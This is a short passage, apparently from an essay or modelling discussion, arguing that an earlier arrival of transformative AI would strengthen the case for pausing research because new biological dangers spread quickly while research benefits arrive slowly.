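An earlier arrival of transformative AI would also strengthen the case for a pause in this model. New biological dangers can spread around the world as soon as someone in a leading country develops them, while the benefits of research take much longer. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the fewer of those benefits people will receive before it does.
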